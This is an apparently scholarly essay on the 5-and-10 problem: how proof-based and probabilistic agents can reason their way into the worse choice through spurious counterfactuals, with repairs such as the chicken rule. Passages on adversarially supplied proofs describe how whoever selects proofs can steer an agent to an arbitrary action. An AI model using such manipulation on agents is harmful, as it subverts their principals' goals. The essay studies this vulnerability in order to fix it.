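By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. This is surprising because the if-then claim looks like something a reasonable system should accept about any sentence. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates the danger of accepting it with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Suppose the conjecture is false but nobody knows it. If the system could prove that the conjecture is true if provable, it could also prove the conjecture itself, which is false.

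*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists what the theorem depends on. Three of the conditions concern provability:

- Necessitation: if the system proves X, it also proves □X.
- Axiom K: □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y).
- Axiom 4: □X → □□X.

The remaining condition is that the system can form sentences that refer to their own provability. In arithmetic we can construct a sentence ψ for which the system proves "ψ ↔ (□ψ → P)", so that ψ amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P". Now assume that the system proves □P → P. It can then prove each of these lines:

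1. □ψ → □(□ψ → P), by necessitation and K, from the construction of ψ.
2. □ψ → (□□ψ → □P), by K.
3. □ψ → □□ψ, by axiom 4.
4. □ψ → □P, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □ψ → P, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. ψ, because line 5 is what ψ is equivalent to.
7. □ψ, by necessitation from line 6.
8. P, from lines 5 and 7.

According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, the logics that game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers ordinarily use for knowledge and belief satisfy these conditions, as arithmetic does, and become inconsistent once they contain self-referential sentences. Logics of knowledge, for example, assume that whatever an agent knows is true. This amounts to □P → P for every P, so by Löb's theorem they can prove every P. Demski and Garrabrant's agent does not assume □P → P for every P, but it can prove it for one particular sentence, because its own action would make that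 sentence true.

### The derivation

With P as "5 yields 5, and 10 yields 0", the argument runs as follows.

1. If P is provable, the agent finds a proof that the $5 pays more, and takes the $5. This follows from the code of A.
2. If the agent takes the $5, U returns 5. This follows from the code of U, and it makes the first half of P true.
3. If the agent takes the $5, it does not take the $10. The second half of P then has a false "if" part and is true as well.
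4. So if P is provable, P is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 use only the source code of the two programs and ordinary logic, so the formal system can carry them out. It therefore proves "if P is provable, then P".
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

The agent then finds a proof, returns 5 and gets $5. Demski and Garrabrant describe such a proof as spurious. It persuades the agent to leave the $10 by establishing that "the agent takes the $10" implies a payoff of $0, but this implication is true only because the agent leaves the $10.

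No step in this proof assumes its conclusion, although the argument sounds circular. Step 4 assumes only that if P is provable, then P is true, and Löb's theorem turns that conditional into a proof of P. The agent also ends up believing nothing false. P is true because the agent returns 5, U returns 5, and the agent does not return 10. The fault is in the decision rule, which treats a true implication about the $10 as if it were information about what the agent would have received by taking it.

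For the same reason, thinking longer does not help, because a longer search only makes the agent more likely to find a proof of P. The agent can also prove the sensible sentence, "5 yields 5, and 10 yields 10", but that sentence does not contradict P. Together they imply that the agent does not take the $10, which is true. Experience cannot correct the agent either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that wrongly underrates an action stops taking it, and so loses the feedback that might have shown the mistake. Here, refusing the $10 also makes the implication true.

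The forum post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* removes the payoffs from the argument to show why it works. An agent can choose between drinking coffee, worth 1, and its own death, worth −100. It follows the rule "if I can prove that I will choose death, I choose death; otherwise I drink coffee". A proof that it will choose death would make it choose death, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and the agent dies. The post argues that Demski and Garrabrant's agent in effect follows the same kind of rule, "if I can prove that I will take the $5, I take the $5". This is because the system can prove that P is true exactly when the agent takes the $5, so a proof of either gives a proof of the other.

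This reduction explains why the dollar amounts hardly matter. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes that a proof of this kind can make an agent that obeys proofs about itself take an arbitrary action, whether the agent finds the proof itself or an adversary presents it. The known fix is for the agent to act against any proof that it will take a given action, which is the idea behind the chicken rule.

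### An objection to the Löb step

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* accepts that false statements imply everything but doubts step 1, the claim that the agent takes the $5 if P is provable. It argues that "the agent proves P" can mean either that a proof of P exists in the system or that the agent's own search finds one.

Suppose first that the agent acts on whichever comparison it proves first, in either direction. Even if P has a proof, the agent might first find a proof that the $10 pays more and stop there. To establish step 1, it would have to prove that no rival proof comes first. The poster thinks it cannot do this, because it would need a general guarantee that its system contains no shorter proof of the contrary. Suppose instead that the agent searches only for a proof of P. Then step 1 holds, but only because the designer has hard-coded an arbitrary sentence into the agent,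 and it is unsurprising that an agent bound to take at most $5 takes $5.

Demski and Garrabrant's agent fits neither description. It searches for a proof of any of the nine sentences, but a proof that the $10 pays more doesn't end the search. The agent takes the $10 only when the search has run out. Only proofs of sentences with x greater than y can end the search early, and they all make the agent return 5. The order of the proofs therefore makes no difference to step 1, and the agent doesn't need to show that its system is consistent. Its search has a limit, so it also can't run forever, which was the poster's fear about an agent that looks only for P.

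The comments on another post, *pitfalls with proofs*, include a dispute about the same step. A critic argues that the sentence the agent has to prove must describe how it reacts to this specific proof, not just which action it takes. The reply is that an agent willing to act on proofs of its own action in general is already vulnerable. This is true of Demski and Garrabrant's agent, whose code has no clause about particular proofs.

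The objection succeeds against an agent that acts on the first comparison it finds in either direction, and Demski and Garrabrant admit to having "slightly cheated" by building in an asymmetry. If the agent instead took the $10 on proof and the $5 by default, Löb's theorem would lead it to take the $10. They also consider an agent that acts on any comparison but tries short proofs first. In this simple world it takes the $10, because the straightforward proof is very short. The argument from Löb's theorem is therefore sound for some designs of proof-based agent but not for others.

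A commenter who answered the poster tried to separate the problem from any particular agent design. For the commenter, the real question is what an agent that takes the $10 should think about a world in which it takes the $5, including how it would have reasoned in that world. The commenter called the breakdown "not at all inevitable" and said that one usually has to alter an algorithm to produce it. The poster fairly replied that this does not defend the Löb step. But the commenter's point answers the complaint that the agent is artificial, since people construct such agents to find out which features of a decision rule cause the failure. Here the feature is a default with an exception for proven improvements, which is not a strange thing to build.

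### Searches of limited length

Step 1 has another gap. In Löb's theorem, "provable" means that a proof of some length exists, but the agent searches only for proofs up to a certain length. If the shortest proof of P were longer than that, the agent would not find it and would take the $10. We need a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.

Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a sentence that mentions the number k. Suppose the system proves, for all k at once, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then p(k) is true for every k above some threshold, and the system can prove this too. The function f has to grow fast enough to allow for the extra length needed to reason about proofs inside the system.

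To apply the theorem to the $5, let the agent's search limit be k characters, and let p(k) be the sentence P for the agent with that limit. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the agent's search covers it, so the agent takes the $5 and p(k) is true. The theorem therefore applies with f(k) = k, and it gives a threshold above which p(k) is true for every k. Since p(k) is true only if the agent takes the $5, every version of the agent with a search limit above that threshold takes the $5.

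The theorem works because most of the argument has a fixed length. As the search limit of k characters rises, the only part that changes is the number k itself, which takes a number of characters proportional to its logarithm to write down. Checking a proof inside the system makes the argument longer, but Critch expects the increase to be roughly proportional to the proof's length in practical theorem provers. The argument's length therefore still grows like the logarithm of k, so the argument fits within the limit once k is large enough.

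Critch's own example is FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent whose source code it can read. It cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will cooperate, and otherwise it defects. When two FairBots play each other and k is large, both cooperate. If there is a short enough proof that they cooperate, they find it and cooperate, so the bounded theorem applies just as it does to P. This is surprising because each program seems to need the other to move first, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got the answer wrong at first. Here the self-fulfilling proof leads to the better outcome, so one cannot dismiss Löbian reasoning as a mistake that a good logic would rule out.

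A computer has since checked the bounded theorem. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) defined a specific proof system, standard arithmetic with two added symbols for the actions. They verified their results in Lean 4, a language whose small core program checks every step of a proof. Critch had assumed that checking a proof inside the system takes work proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it suffices. Their version of the theorem also concludes directly that a proof of at most k symbols exists for every k above the threshold. However, it does not give the threshold's value, so it does not show how long an agent has to search before it goes wrong.

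One of their programs for playing the prisoner's dilemma, DIMCID, makes the same mistake as the agent that takes the $5. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise it cooperates. If it finds a proof, it defects, so "I cooperate" is false and the implication is true whatever the opponent does. By the bounded theorem, a DIMCID with a large enough search limit finds such a proof against every opponent. Critch, Dennis and Russell had stated in an earlier paper that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show that it defects, because it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" even about an opponent that never defects. The machine-checked argument has the same form as the derivation of P, so it is good evidence for the disputed step.

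An agent that acts on the first comparison it finds, in either direction, is harder to analyse. A proof that such an agent reaches P must also show that its search for rival proofs fails, and a proof of that failure may be longer than the search limit. Consider a program that looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. A sound system contains no such proof, because the program would respond to it by cooperating, which would make the proved statement false. The program therefore defects, but no proof of at most k symbols shows that it does. A proof that the search fails would also establish that the program defects, so the failure of a search cannot always be proved within the search's own limit.

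In Demski and Garrabrant's agent, taking the $5 depends on a proof search succeeding, and taking the $10 depends on the same search failing. A success is easy to verify, since one only has to show the proof. This gives the $5 an advantage unrelated to its value. How much longer a proof of failure has to be is an open question in logic. Duclaux and colleagues connect this question to the length of the shortest proof that a system has no short contradictions.

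### A program that supplies the proof

Slepnev's 2012 example, in which the agent acts on a proof supplied from outside, moves the search out of the agent altogether. In his first attempt, the agent A took the proof itself as its input, so the proof had to contain statements about A running on that very proof. No proof is long enough to contain itself in full. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* he therefore added a program Q that generates the proof, so that the proof can refer to Q, which is short. Lightly rewritten, the programs are:

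```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1:  return 5
    otherwise:      return 10

A(proof):
    if proof is a valid proof, for some action a and payoff u, that
            A(Q()) = a → U() = u   and   A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u:
        return a
    otherwise: choose by some other method
```

Let X be the sentence "A(Q()) = 1 → U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5". According to X, action 1 yields 5 and nothing else yields more. Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, and returns that proof. If X is provable, Q finds a proof, the agent accepts it and returns 1, and U returns 5. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is true because A(Q()) ≠ 1 is false. So if X is provable, it is true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem X is provable. The agent takes action 1 and gets 5, although any other action would have paid 10.

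Since Q searches without a limit, the ordinary version of Löb's theorem is enough. The example is also harder to dismiss as the result of a lopsided agent design, because the agent's rule treats all actions alike and requires a proof that the chosen action is at least as good as every alternative. The bias is entirely in Q, which looks for a proof of one particular sentence. A different Q, searching for a non-spurious proof that some other action yields 10, would have led the same agent to the better payoff.

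Slepnev concludes from the example that the "mathematical intuition subroutine", which Dai had left unspecified, cannot be just any source of valid mathematical arguments, because valid arguments can make the agent choose arbitrary actions. Although the agent checks every proof it receives and never accepts an invalid one, whoever chooses the proofs also chooses the action. The proof searchers in some of his earlier posts behaved well by construction, because of how they searched rather than because the proofs they found were valid.

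### Honest proofs grow and spurious ones do not

Q is malicious by design, but Slepnev was more troubled that a designer could produce something like it by accident. Suppose that the branch of U that returns 10 first has to carry out a long, complicated computation. A proof that the action leading to 10 is best has to follow that computation to its end to establish the payoff. The spurious proof doesn't, because it can establish "A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5" just by showing that A returns 1, regardless of what U would have done otherwise.

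Suppose the honest proof takes 1,000 characters and the spurious one takes 5,000. A program that tries short proofs first finds the honest proof, and the agent gets $10. Now suppose the $10 branch also contains a computation that takes a million characters to follow. The honest proof grows to about 1,001,000 characters, while the spurious one stays at about 5,000. The same program now finds the spurious proof first, and the agent gets $5.

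Demski and Garrabrant conclude that their agent, which acts on a comparison in either direction, takes the $10 in the simple world. But if we replace that world with one that provably behaves identically and is harder to predict, the shortest proof bypasses the complicated part and is spurious. *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* gives the same reason, in its discussion, for not relying on an agent that accepts a proof in favour of either bill. Such an agent will probably find the correct proof first in simple cases, but a spurious proof is more likely to come first as the universe gets more complicated. An agent that succeeds in the simple textbook case may therefore fail when the payoffs are the same but take longer to work out.

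An agent can also make the right choice through bad reasoning. If the long branch returned 0 instead of 10, action 1 would be the right choice, but the agent might still choose it because of the spurious proof. Someone who saw only the agent's choices would have no reason to suspect its reasoning.

### Which agents are exposed

The derivation helps explain the contrast Fallenstein drew in 2013 between agents that accept a good enough payoff and agents that compare payoffs. The first kind, called a "satisficer", follows a rule that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had proposed for agents that reason about their successors. It takes an action only if it has proved that the action achieves its goal, which for a satisficer is a minimum payoff. With a minimum of 7, the agent takes the $5 only if it proves "A = 5 → U ≥ 7".

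The same derivation fails for this sentence. Suppose that "A = 5 → U ≥ 7" is provable, and that the agent therefore takes the $5. The "if" part is then true, but U returns 5, so the sentence is false. Its provability does not make it true, so step 4 fails and Löb's theorem cannot be applied. A satisficer acts only on a claim about the action it actually takes, and the actual payoff can show that claim to be false. If the minimum were 5, the agent might well take the $5, but it would then have met its goal with no error in its reasoning.

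A maximiser also relies on a claim about the payoff of the action it does not take, and no observation can refute that claim. Fallenstein treats Slepnev's 2010 design as vulnerable for this reason. That seems right for an agent that settles on one proved payoff for each action and compares them. The version that collects every proof before acting is protected, as described earlier, because a proof that it will not take the $10 would also give it a decisive reason to take the $10.

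Fallenstein argues that a "meliorizer", an agent that only seeks to improve on a fallback action, has the same weakness as a maximiser. So the problem would remain even if we rejected maximisers as unrealistic on the grounds that, outside toy problems, an agent can rarely find the best action, let alone prove that it is the best.

Demski and Garrabrant's agent is a meliorizer in this sense, with the $10 as its fallback. An engineer might choose the same structure for safety, so that the system keeps to a known good action unless it can prove that another is better. This is safe only if the proof compares what the two actions would actually bring about. With material implication, "if the agent takes the safe action, the outcome is bad" is true whenever the agent doesn't take the safe action.

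## What happens when the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs

The proof-based agents go wrong because a material implication with a false "if" part is true regardless of the payoff in its "then" part. Conditional probability does not have this defect, because an agent can think it unlikely that it will take the $10 and still be confident of having $10 if it does. But an agent that compares conditional expected payoffs, as EDT recommends, can still run into the 5-and-10 problem. It needs a positive probability for each option, and even then its estimate for the option it rarely takes can be badly misleading.

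### Dividing by zero

The expected payoff conditional on taking the $10 is:

E(U | A = 10) = Σ_u u × P(U = u and A = 10) / P(A = 10)

If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, every term in the sum for taking the $10 is 0/0. The same formula gives 5 for taking the $5.

The agent now has to compare 5 with an undefined value, and its choice depends on how its programmer handled the error. If the program skips options without a value, or records them as 0, the agent takes the $5, as it was certain it would. For an agent certain of taking the $10, the value of taking the $5 is undefined, so under the same rule it takes the $10. Both agents are right about what they will do, and the calculation doesn't favour the $10 over the $5.

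### How knowing its own code makes the agent certain

An agent would not divide by zero if it were uncertain which bill it would take, but it cannot be uncertain if it knows its own source code and is certain of every logical truth. If its program returns 5, "A() = 5" follows from the code by a finite calculation, so the agent must be certain of it before comparing the bills, even though its output depends on that comparison.

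In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) finds the same difficulty in a version of UDT that conditions on statements such as "my algorithm always follows this policy". If the agent knows enough about its own probabilities, it can work out some of its expected payoffs and deduce that it will not follow certain policies. It then has to condition on statements of probability 0, the probabilistic counterpart of a spurious counterfactual. He takes this as a reason to develop theories of logical uncertainty that allow an agent to be unsure of what follows from its own beliefs.

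Such uncertainty would help if the agent could know its decision rule without knowing the rule's output. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) make this assumption in *Understanding Trust* when they study whether an agent would want to modify itself. Their agent knows that it takes whichever action has the highest expected payoff, but not which action that is. "I take the $10" is then neither a contradiction nor a tautology to the agent, so it can safely condition on the statement. The assumption is reasonable when the best action is hard to find. In the 5-and-10 problem, though, an agent that knows its own rule can work out its choice with a short calculation. Demski and Garrabrant say that giving up logical omniscience does not remove the problem, because a realistic agent may still deduce what it will do.

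### When taking the $10 would be a malfunction

An agent may know its source code perfectly and still give a small probability to taking the $10, because its hardware can fail. The expected payoff conditional on taking the $10 is then defined, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that this doesn't make it reasonable. They imagine an agent that is confident it will take the left-hand path. It reasons that a cosmic ray could damage its circuits and send it right, but that it would then be insane, with many other bad consequences. If this is why the agent always goes left, its reasoning has gone wrong.

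Suppose an agent choosing between the two bills takes the $10 with probability 0.001, and a faulty circuit causes 90 percent of those choices. The fault also does $100 of damage, so in those cases the agent loses $90 overall.

| What happens | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the $5 | 0.999 | $5 |
| A fault makes it take the $10 | 0.0009 | −$90 |
| It takes the $10 without a fault | 0.0001 | $10 |

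E(U | A = 10) = (0.0009 × −90 + 0.0001 × 10) / 0.001 = −80

The agent compares −$80 with $5 and takes the $5. Its arithmetic and probabilities are correct, but a healthy agent that took the $10 would have $10. The calculation confuses what taking the $10 causes with what it indicates about the agent's circuits.

Making the agent more reliable can make the problem worse. If it becomes ten times less likely to take the $10 without a fault and the fault rate stays the same, faults account for about 99 percent of the cases in which it takes the $10.

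The misleading estimate also depends on the agent's expecting to take the $5. Let q be the total probability that it takes the $10, and keep the probability of a fault at 0.0009. The expected damage is then 0.09/q dollars, so:

E(U | A = 10) = 10 − 0.09/q

When q is 0.001, this is −80. When q is 0.5, it is 9.82. The two bills have equal value when q is 0.018, so an agent that initially gives itself more than a 1.8 percent chance of taking the $10 sees that the $10 is the better choice. Some theories of deliberation let the agent revise q as it thinks. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes a rule under which the probability of an act rises at a rate proportional to that act's advantage in expected payoff. Under this rule, an agent that starts above 1.8 percent grows steadily more confident that it will take the $10, while one that starts below grows more confident that it will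 take the $5. Both agents end up doing what they expected, though the second gets $5 less.

The faulty circuit resembles the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, since it causes both the act and the bad outcome. The tickle defence suggests letting the agent test its circuits before it chooses. If it finds no fault, the only remaining cases in which it takes the $10 are those that pay $10. But if a healthy agent running this code always takes the $5, a clean test result reduces the probability of taking the $10 to zero, and the expected value of taking it is undefined again.

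Uncertainty about the world, as opposed to the hardware, does not reliably help either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the 5-and-10 problem can still have the usual trouble within that 95 percent. Suppose it calculates a payoff for each bill under each hypothesis and weights the payoffs by its probabilities. If a spurious proof leads it to assign the $10 a payoff of $0 in the 95 percent case, a correct payoff of $10 in the remaining 5 percent raises that bill's expected value to only $0.50, while the $5 is worth $5 under both hypotheses.

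### Why experience does not correct the mistake

Like the proof-based agent, an agent that undervalues the $10 and so never takes it gets no evidence of its mistake. An agent that thinks the $10 bill is worth $12 takes it and learns that it is worth only $10.

Recent work on agents that predict their own behaviour shows how a mistake of this kind can survive even very good learning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that spread their probability over "universes", each a complete hypothesis about how both the agent and its surroundings behave. Such an agent values an act by conditioning on it, so no act can have probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore assume a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent gives every finite history positive probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random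 satisfies this assumption. They also prove that if the agent gives enough initial weight to the true universe, its predictions almost surely become correct.

That guarantee covers the histories the true universe actually produces, and a small example shows what it leaves out. An agent chooses between the two bills again and again, and either bill would in fact pay its face value. The agent considers only two universes:

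- In universe 1, which starts with probability 0.9, the agent always takes the $5 and gets $5.
- In universe 2, which starts with probability 0.1, the agent chooses by tossing a coin. The $5 bill pays $5 and the $10 bill pays nothing, each with probability 0.98. Each of the other two payoffs from the set {0, 5, 10} has probability 0.01.

If the agent conditions on taking the $10, it rules out universe 1, because it never takes the $10 there. In universe 2, taking the $10 has an expected payoff of $0.15. Taking the $5 is worth $5 in either universe, so the agent takes the $5, as universe 1 predicts. After ten rounds, the probability of universe 2 has fallen below one in 10,000 and the agent's predictions are nearly perfect. It still values taking the $10 at $0.15, because universe 2 remains its only source of information about that act.

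The example satisfies both assumptions. An agent with a wider range of hypotheses would consider universes in which the $10 pays in full, and might well take the $10. But whether it does depends on the probabilities it started with, since watching itself take the $5 gives it no evidence about what the $10 pays. The theory also guarantees only that the agent ends up close to its best response to its own beliefs, and an agent that takes the $5 forever can meet that standard.

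In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) show that a model of this general kind can fail even for actions the agent does take. They study a variant of AIXI, an idealised learning agent, that predicts its actions and observations as a single sequence. In their simplest environment, the reward equals the action, much as the payoff equals the bill in the 5-and-10 problem. For some sequences of actions, the model fails to learn this rule, and the probability it gives to the correct sequence of rewards tends to zero.

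The proof lets an adversary choose the sequence of actions, and Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether the agent's own choices would ever produce such a sequence. They also prove that rescaling the model's probabilities so that they always add up to 1 lets the model learn deterministic environments. This guarantee covers the rewards the agent receives, but it doesn't cover the reward for taking the $10 if the agent always takes the $5.

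### Logical inductors and the trader who never loses

An agent that is not logically omniscient needs probabilities for mathematical claims it has not yet settled, including claims about its own output. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and several colleagues introduced in 2016, is a method of producing them. It works like a market in which simple programs called traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a given sentence is true. The contract's price serves as the sentence's probability. The market counts as a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Traders whose bets succeed gain wealth and influence over prices, so the probabilities improve with time.

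Some people argue that this solves the 5-and-10 problem. They say a trader might make the $10 look worthless once or twice but would lose money each time. Because its losses are limited, it could not keep the agent taking the $5 forever.

Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains why the trader need not lose any money. His agent faces the 5-and-10 problem repeatedly. Each time, it uses the current market prices to estimate its payoff conditional on taking each bill, and it takes the bill with the higher estimate. Garrabrant constructs a logical inductor in which one trader begins with most of the wealth and spends it on conditional contracts. These are bets that become void if their condition turns out to be false, so that the trader gets its stake back. Each round then goes as follows:

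1. The trader bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and that it will get, say, nothing if it takes the $10. No other trader has enough money to move the prices much.
2. The agent consults the prices and takes the $5.
3. The bets about the $5 were accurate, so the trader loses nothing on them.
4. The bets about the $10 are void, so the trader loses nothing on them either.
5. The trader still has its wealth and does the same in the next round.

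A better-informed trader could bet that taking the $10 would pay $10, but that bet would be void too. Nobody can profit from the false price, so the market still counts as a logical inductor. The argument from limited losses fails because it works only if a false price costs somebody money.

According to a comment beneath the post, a modified inductor would handle this example. Its prices would respect the rules of propositional logic, and it would give probability 1 to everything already proved. Since the agent's payoff is by definition the bill it takes, "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" is easy to prove. The inductor would then assign probability zero to the agent taking the $10 and getting something else. As long as taking the $10 has positive probability, the payoff conditional on taking it must be $10, however the wealthy trader bets.

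This reply seems right about the example, but the commenter concedes that the example only illustrates a wider problem. Logical induction is meant for cases in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions pay and must generalise from experience instead, so no proof fixes the price. According to the same discussion, a hostile trader with most of the wealth is a worst case. Garrabrant's construction shows that logical induction does not guarantee that the agent takes the $10, but it does not show that a typical inductor would lead the agent to take the $5.

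Another reader suggested giving money to traders who bet that every action has at least some small probability. The reply was that raising the price is not enough. The wealthy trader loses money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the $10, which is why exploration was proposed.

### Can a deliberating agent have probabilities for its own acts?

All of this assumes that an agent can assign probabilities to the acts it is choosing between. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi reject that assumption, and Levi's slogan is "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* distinguishes two versions of the claim. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent does not assign probability 0 or 1 to any of its options. The strong thesis, which Spohn and Levi defend, is that it does not assign them any probabilities at all.

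Spohn's argument relies on the common practice of measuring a person's probability for something by the bets she would accept on it. Someone who thinks a proposition has probability 0.5 should pay up to 50 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is true. If the agent at the table is offered a bet that it will take the $5, it can win only by giving up the extra $5 it would get from taking the $10, so it accepts only if the bet's net gain is more than $5. It therefore pays $90 for a bet that returns $96, as though taking the $5 were at least about 94 percent probable. But it refuses to pay $1 for a bet that returns $5, as though the probability were at most 20 percent, so no single probability fits both responses.

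Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, considers a bet on the better option. Suppose the agent can buy a bet that returns $1 if the agent takes the $10. It can guarantee a win by taking the $10, so it should be willing to pay up to $1 for the bet. If its probability equals its betting rate, it must be certain that it will take the $10. Levi thinks the $5 then stops being a real option, because the agent has ruled it out. A theory of rational choice would be redundant, since the only available options would be the ones it already recommends. He concludes that the agent should not assign probabilities to its own choices.

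The critics object to using bets in this way. Rabinowicz notes that an agent with any doubt about whether it will take the $10 may be wary of paying nearly $1 for a bet that can gain it almost nothing. Levi replies that an agent cannot have such doubt about an act it controls. Joyce argues in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions* (2002) that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. Joyce's position seems stronger, because a bet on an agent's own act gives the agent a new reason to perform or avoid it. The agent's willingness to bet is therefore a poor guide to what it believed before the offer.

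Levi's more modest fallback position is that an agent could have probabilities for its options without contradicting itself, but that they would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) disagrees and suggests many roles they could play. Joyce takes a position between the two, holding that beliefs about one's own acts play no part in justifying the choice, but that any plausible account of human agency must include them.

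If Levi and Spohn are right, the agent assigns no probability to taking the $10, so it never assigns it probability zero. It must then start with the conditional probability of each payoff given each act, rather than calculating it from a ratio. Rabinowicz and Levi agree that a decision theory can work this way. In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent would start with "given that I take the $10, I get $10". But this is advice about how to deliberate, and a programmer still has to stop the agent from deducing its choice. Rabinowicz mentions one way to picture this, in which the mind has separate modules for belief and choice, and the choice module has no access to predictions of its own choice.

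If the critics are right, the agent may assign probabilities to its own acts, and their arguments don't rule out a probability of zero. The agent then needs another way to value an act it is certain not to perform. Rabinowicz suggests that conditional probabilities might be allowed even when the condition has probability zero, and required to match the usual ratio only when the condition has positive probability. Taking the $10 would then have a defined value. But the requirement doesn't limit that value, so it allows "given that I take the $10, I get nothing" as readily as the correct answer, much as material implication does.

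The dispute also bears on Newcomb's problem, though with a milder result. Suppose the agent believes that the predictor is right 90 percent of the time in both senses of the phrase. Given either forecast, the agent acts as forecast with probability 0.9, and given either act, the forecast matches it with probability 0.9. Write a for the probability that the agent takes one box and f for the probability that the predictor forecast one box. Rabinowicz's equations for recovering the probability of an act then give:

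a = 0.9f + 0.1(1 − f)

f = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a)

The only solution is a = f = 0.5, so the agent's beliefs about the predictor commit it to a probability of 0.5 for its own act. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem, as philosophers usually describe it, is not a proper decision problem. Someone who accepts probabilities for an agent's own acts need not worry, since a probability of 0.5 causes no division by zero. EDT also doesn't need half of the beliefs about the predictor, because it never uses the probability of an act given a forecast.

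### Why people take the $10

People take the $10 even when they know in advance that they will, so one could object that the difficulty is just a product of bad formal models. Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show how little anyone understands about evaluating actions, even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to choose the larger sum. They agree that people choose easily, and they do not predict that future machines will take the $5 because they have worked out their own actions.

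They also explain why the right answer looks so obvious. When we describe the problem, we stand outside it and can imagine putting different agents in front of the table. Doing so already separates the agent from the rest of the world, which lets us read off the payoff for each choice. An agent inside the problem cannot observe how its payoff depends on its choice, because it sees only the result of the choice it actually makes.

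Demski and Garrabrant argue that the puzzle would remain even if there were no correct counterfactuals and agents simply invented them, because people and other intelligent agents still do something that leads them to good decisions. The human case is therefore good evidence that a workable method exists, though it does not show what the method is. The method must involve more than conditional probability, since an agent can follow that rule correctly and still take the $5.

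## Ways to make the agent take the $10, and what each costs

An agent that reasons by proof takes the $5 because, if its formal system proves that the agent does not take the $10, the system can then prove any payoff for taking it. A designer can try to prevent that first proof or build the agent so that the proof does no harm. An agent that learns from experience needs a different fix, since it has to take the $10 occasionally to learn its payoff. A more drastic option is to remove the agent's own decision from its reasoning.

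### The chicken rule

The best-known repair tells the agent to do whatever it has proved it will not do. Vladimir Nesov formulated it in April 2011 as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity", and Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) built it into a complete agent. Its nickname, "playing chicken with the universe", comes from the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. With S for the agent's formal system, the agent works in three steps:

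1. If S proves, for some action, that the agent will not take it, the agent takes that action at once.
2. For each action, the agent finds a payoff u for which S proves "if A returns this action, U returns u". If some action has no such payoff, the agent gives up.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

Suppose S is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. If S proved "A ≠ 10", step 1 would make the agent return 10, and S would have proved a falsehood. So S has no proof of "A ≠ 10", and for the same reason it has no proof of "A ≠ 5". The agent therefore never acts on step 1, but the step still protects it because of what the agent would do if it found such a proof.

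This also means that the agent finds only the correct payoff for each action in step 2. The code of U lets S prove "A = 10 → U = 10". If S could also prove "A = 10 → U = 0", it could prove that A ≠ 10, since U cannot return both values, but we have just seen that S cannot prove this. S can therefore prove only a payoff of 10 for the $10 and only 5 for the $5, so the agent takes the $10. By the same argument, it takes one box in Newcomb's problem, which is the example Slepnev uses.

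Slepnev values the result partly because it gives the word "optimal" a clear meaning. In a deterministic world, every implication about an untaken action is true, so it is hard to define what the agent "would have" got by taking it. His agent is optimal in the sense that it takes any action S proves to be best.

S cannot carry out this argument itself, because the argument assumes that S is sound. We can carry it out in a stronger system without triggering step 1, which responds only to proofs in S. For example, if S is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, we can reason about the agent in set theory. One commenter on the post mistook the argument for a contradiction, because proving that the agent takes one action also proves that it does not take the other, and step 1 then seems to make the agent take the action just ruled out.

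### What the chicken rule costs

To get past step 1, the agent has to know that no proof of a certain kind exists, however long. No ordinary program can search through infinitely many proofs, so Slepnev gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a given program ever stops. The agent uses it to check whether a program that searches for such a proof would ever stop. Limiting the search would make the agent computable, but Slepnev dislikes this because the limit is arbitrary and does not come from the decision problem.

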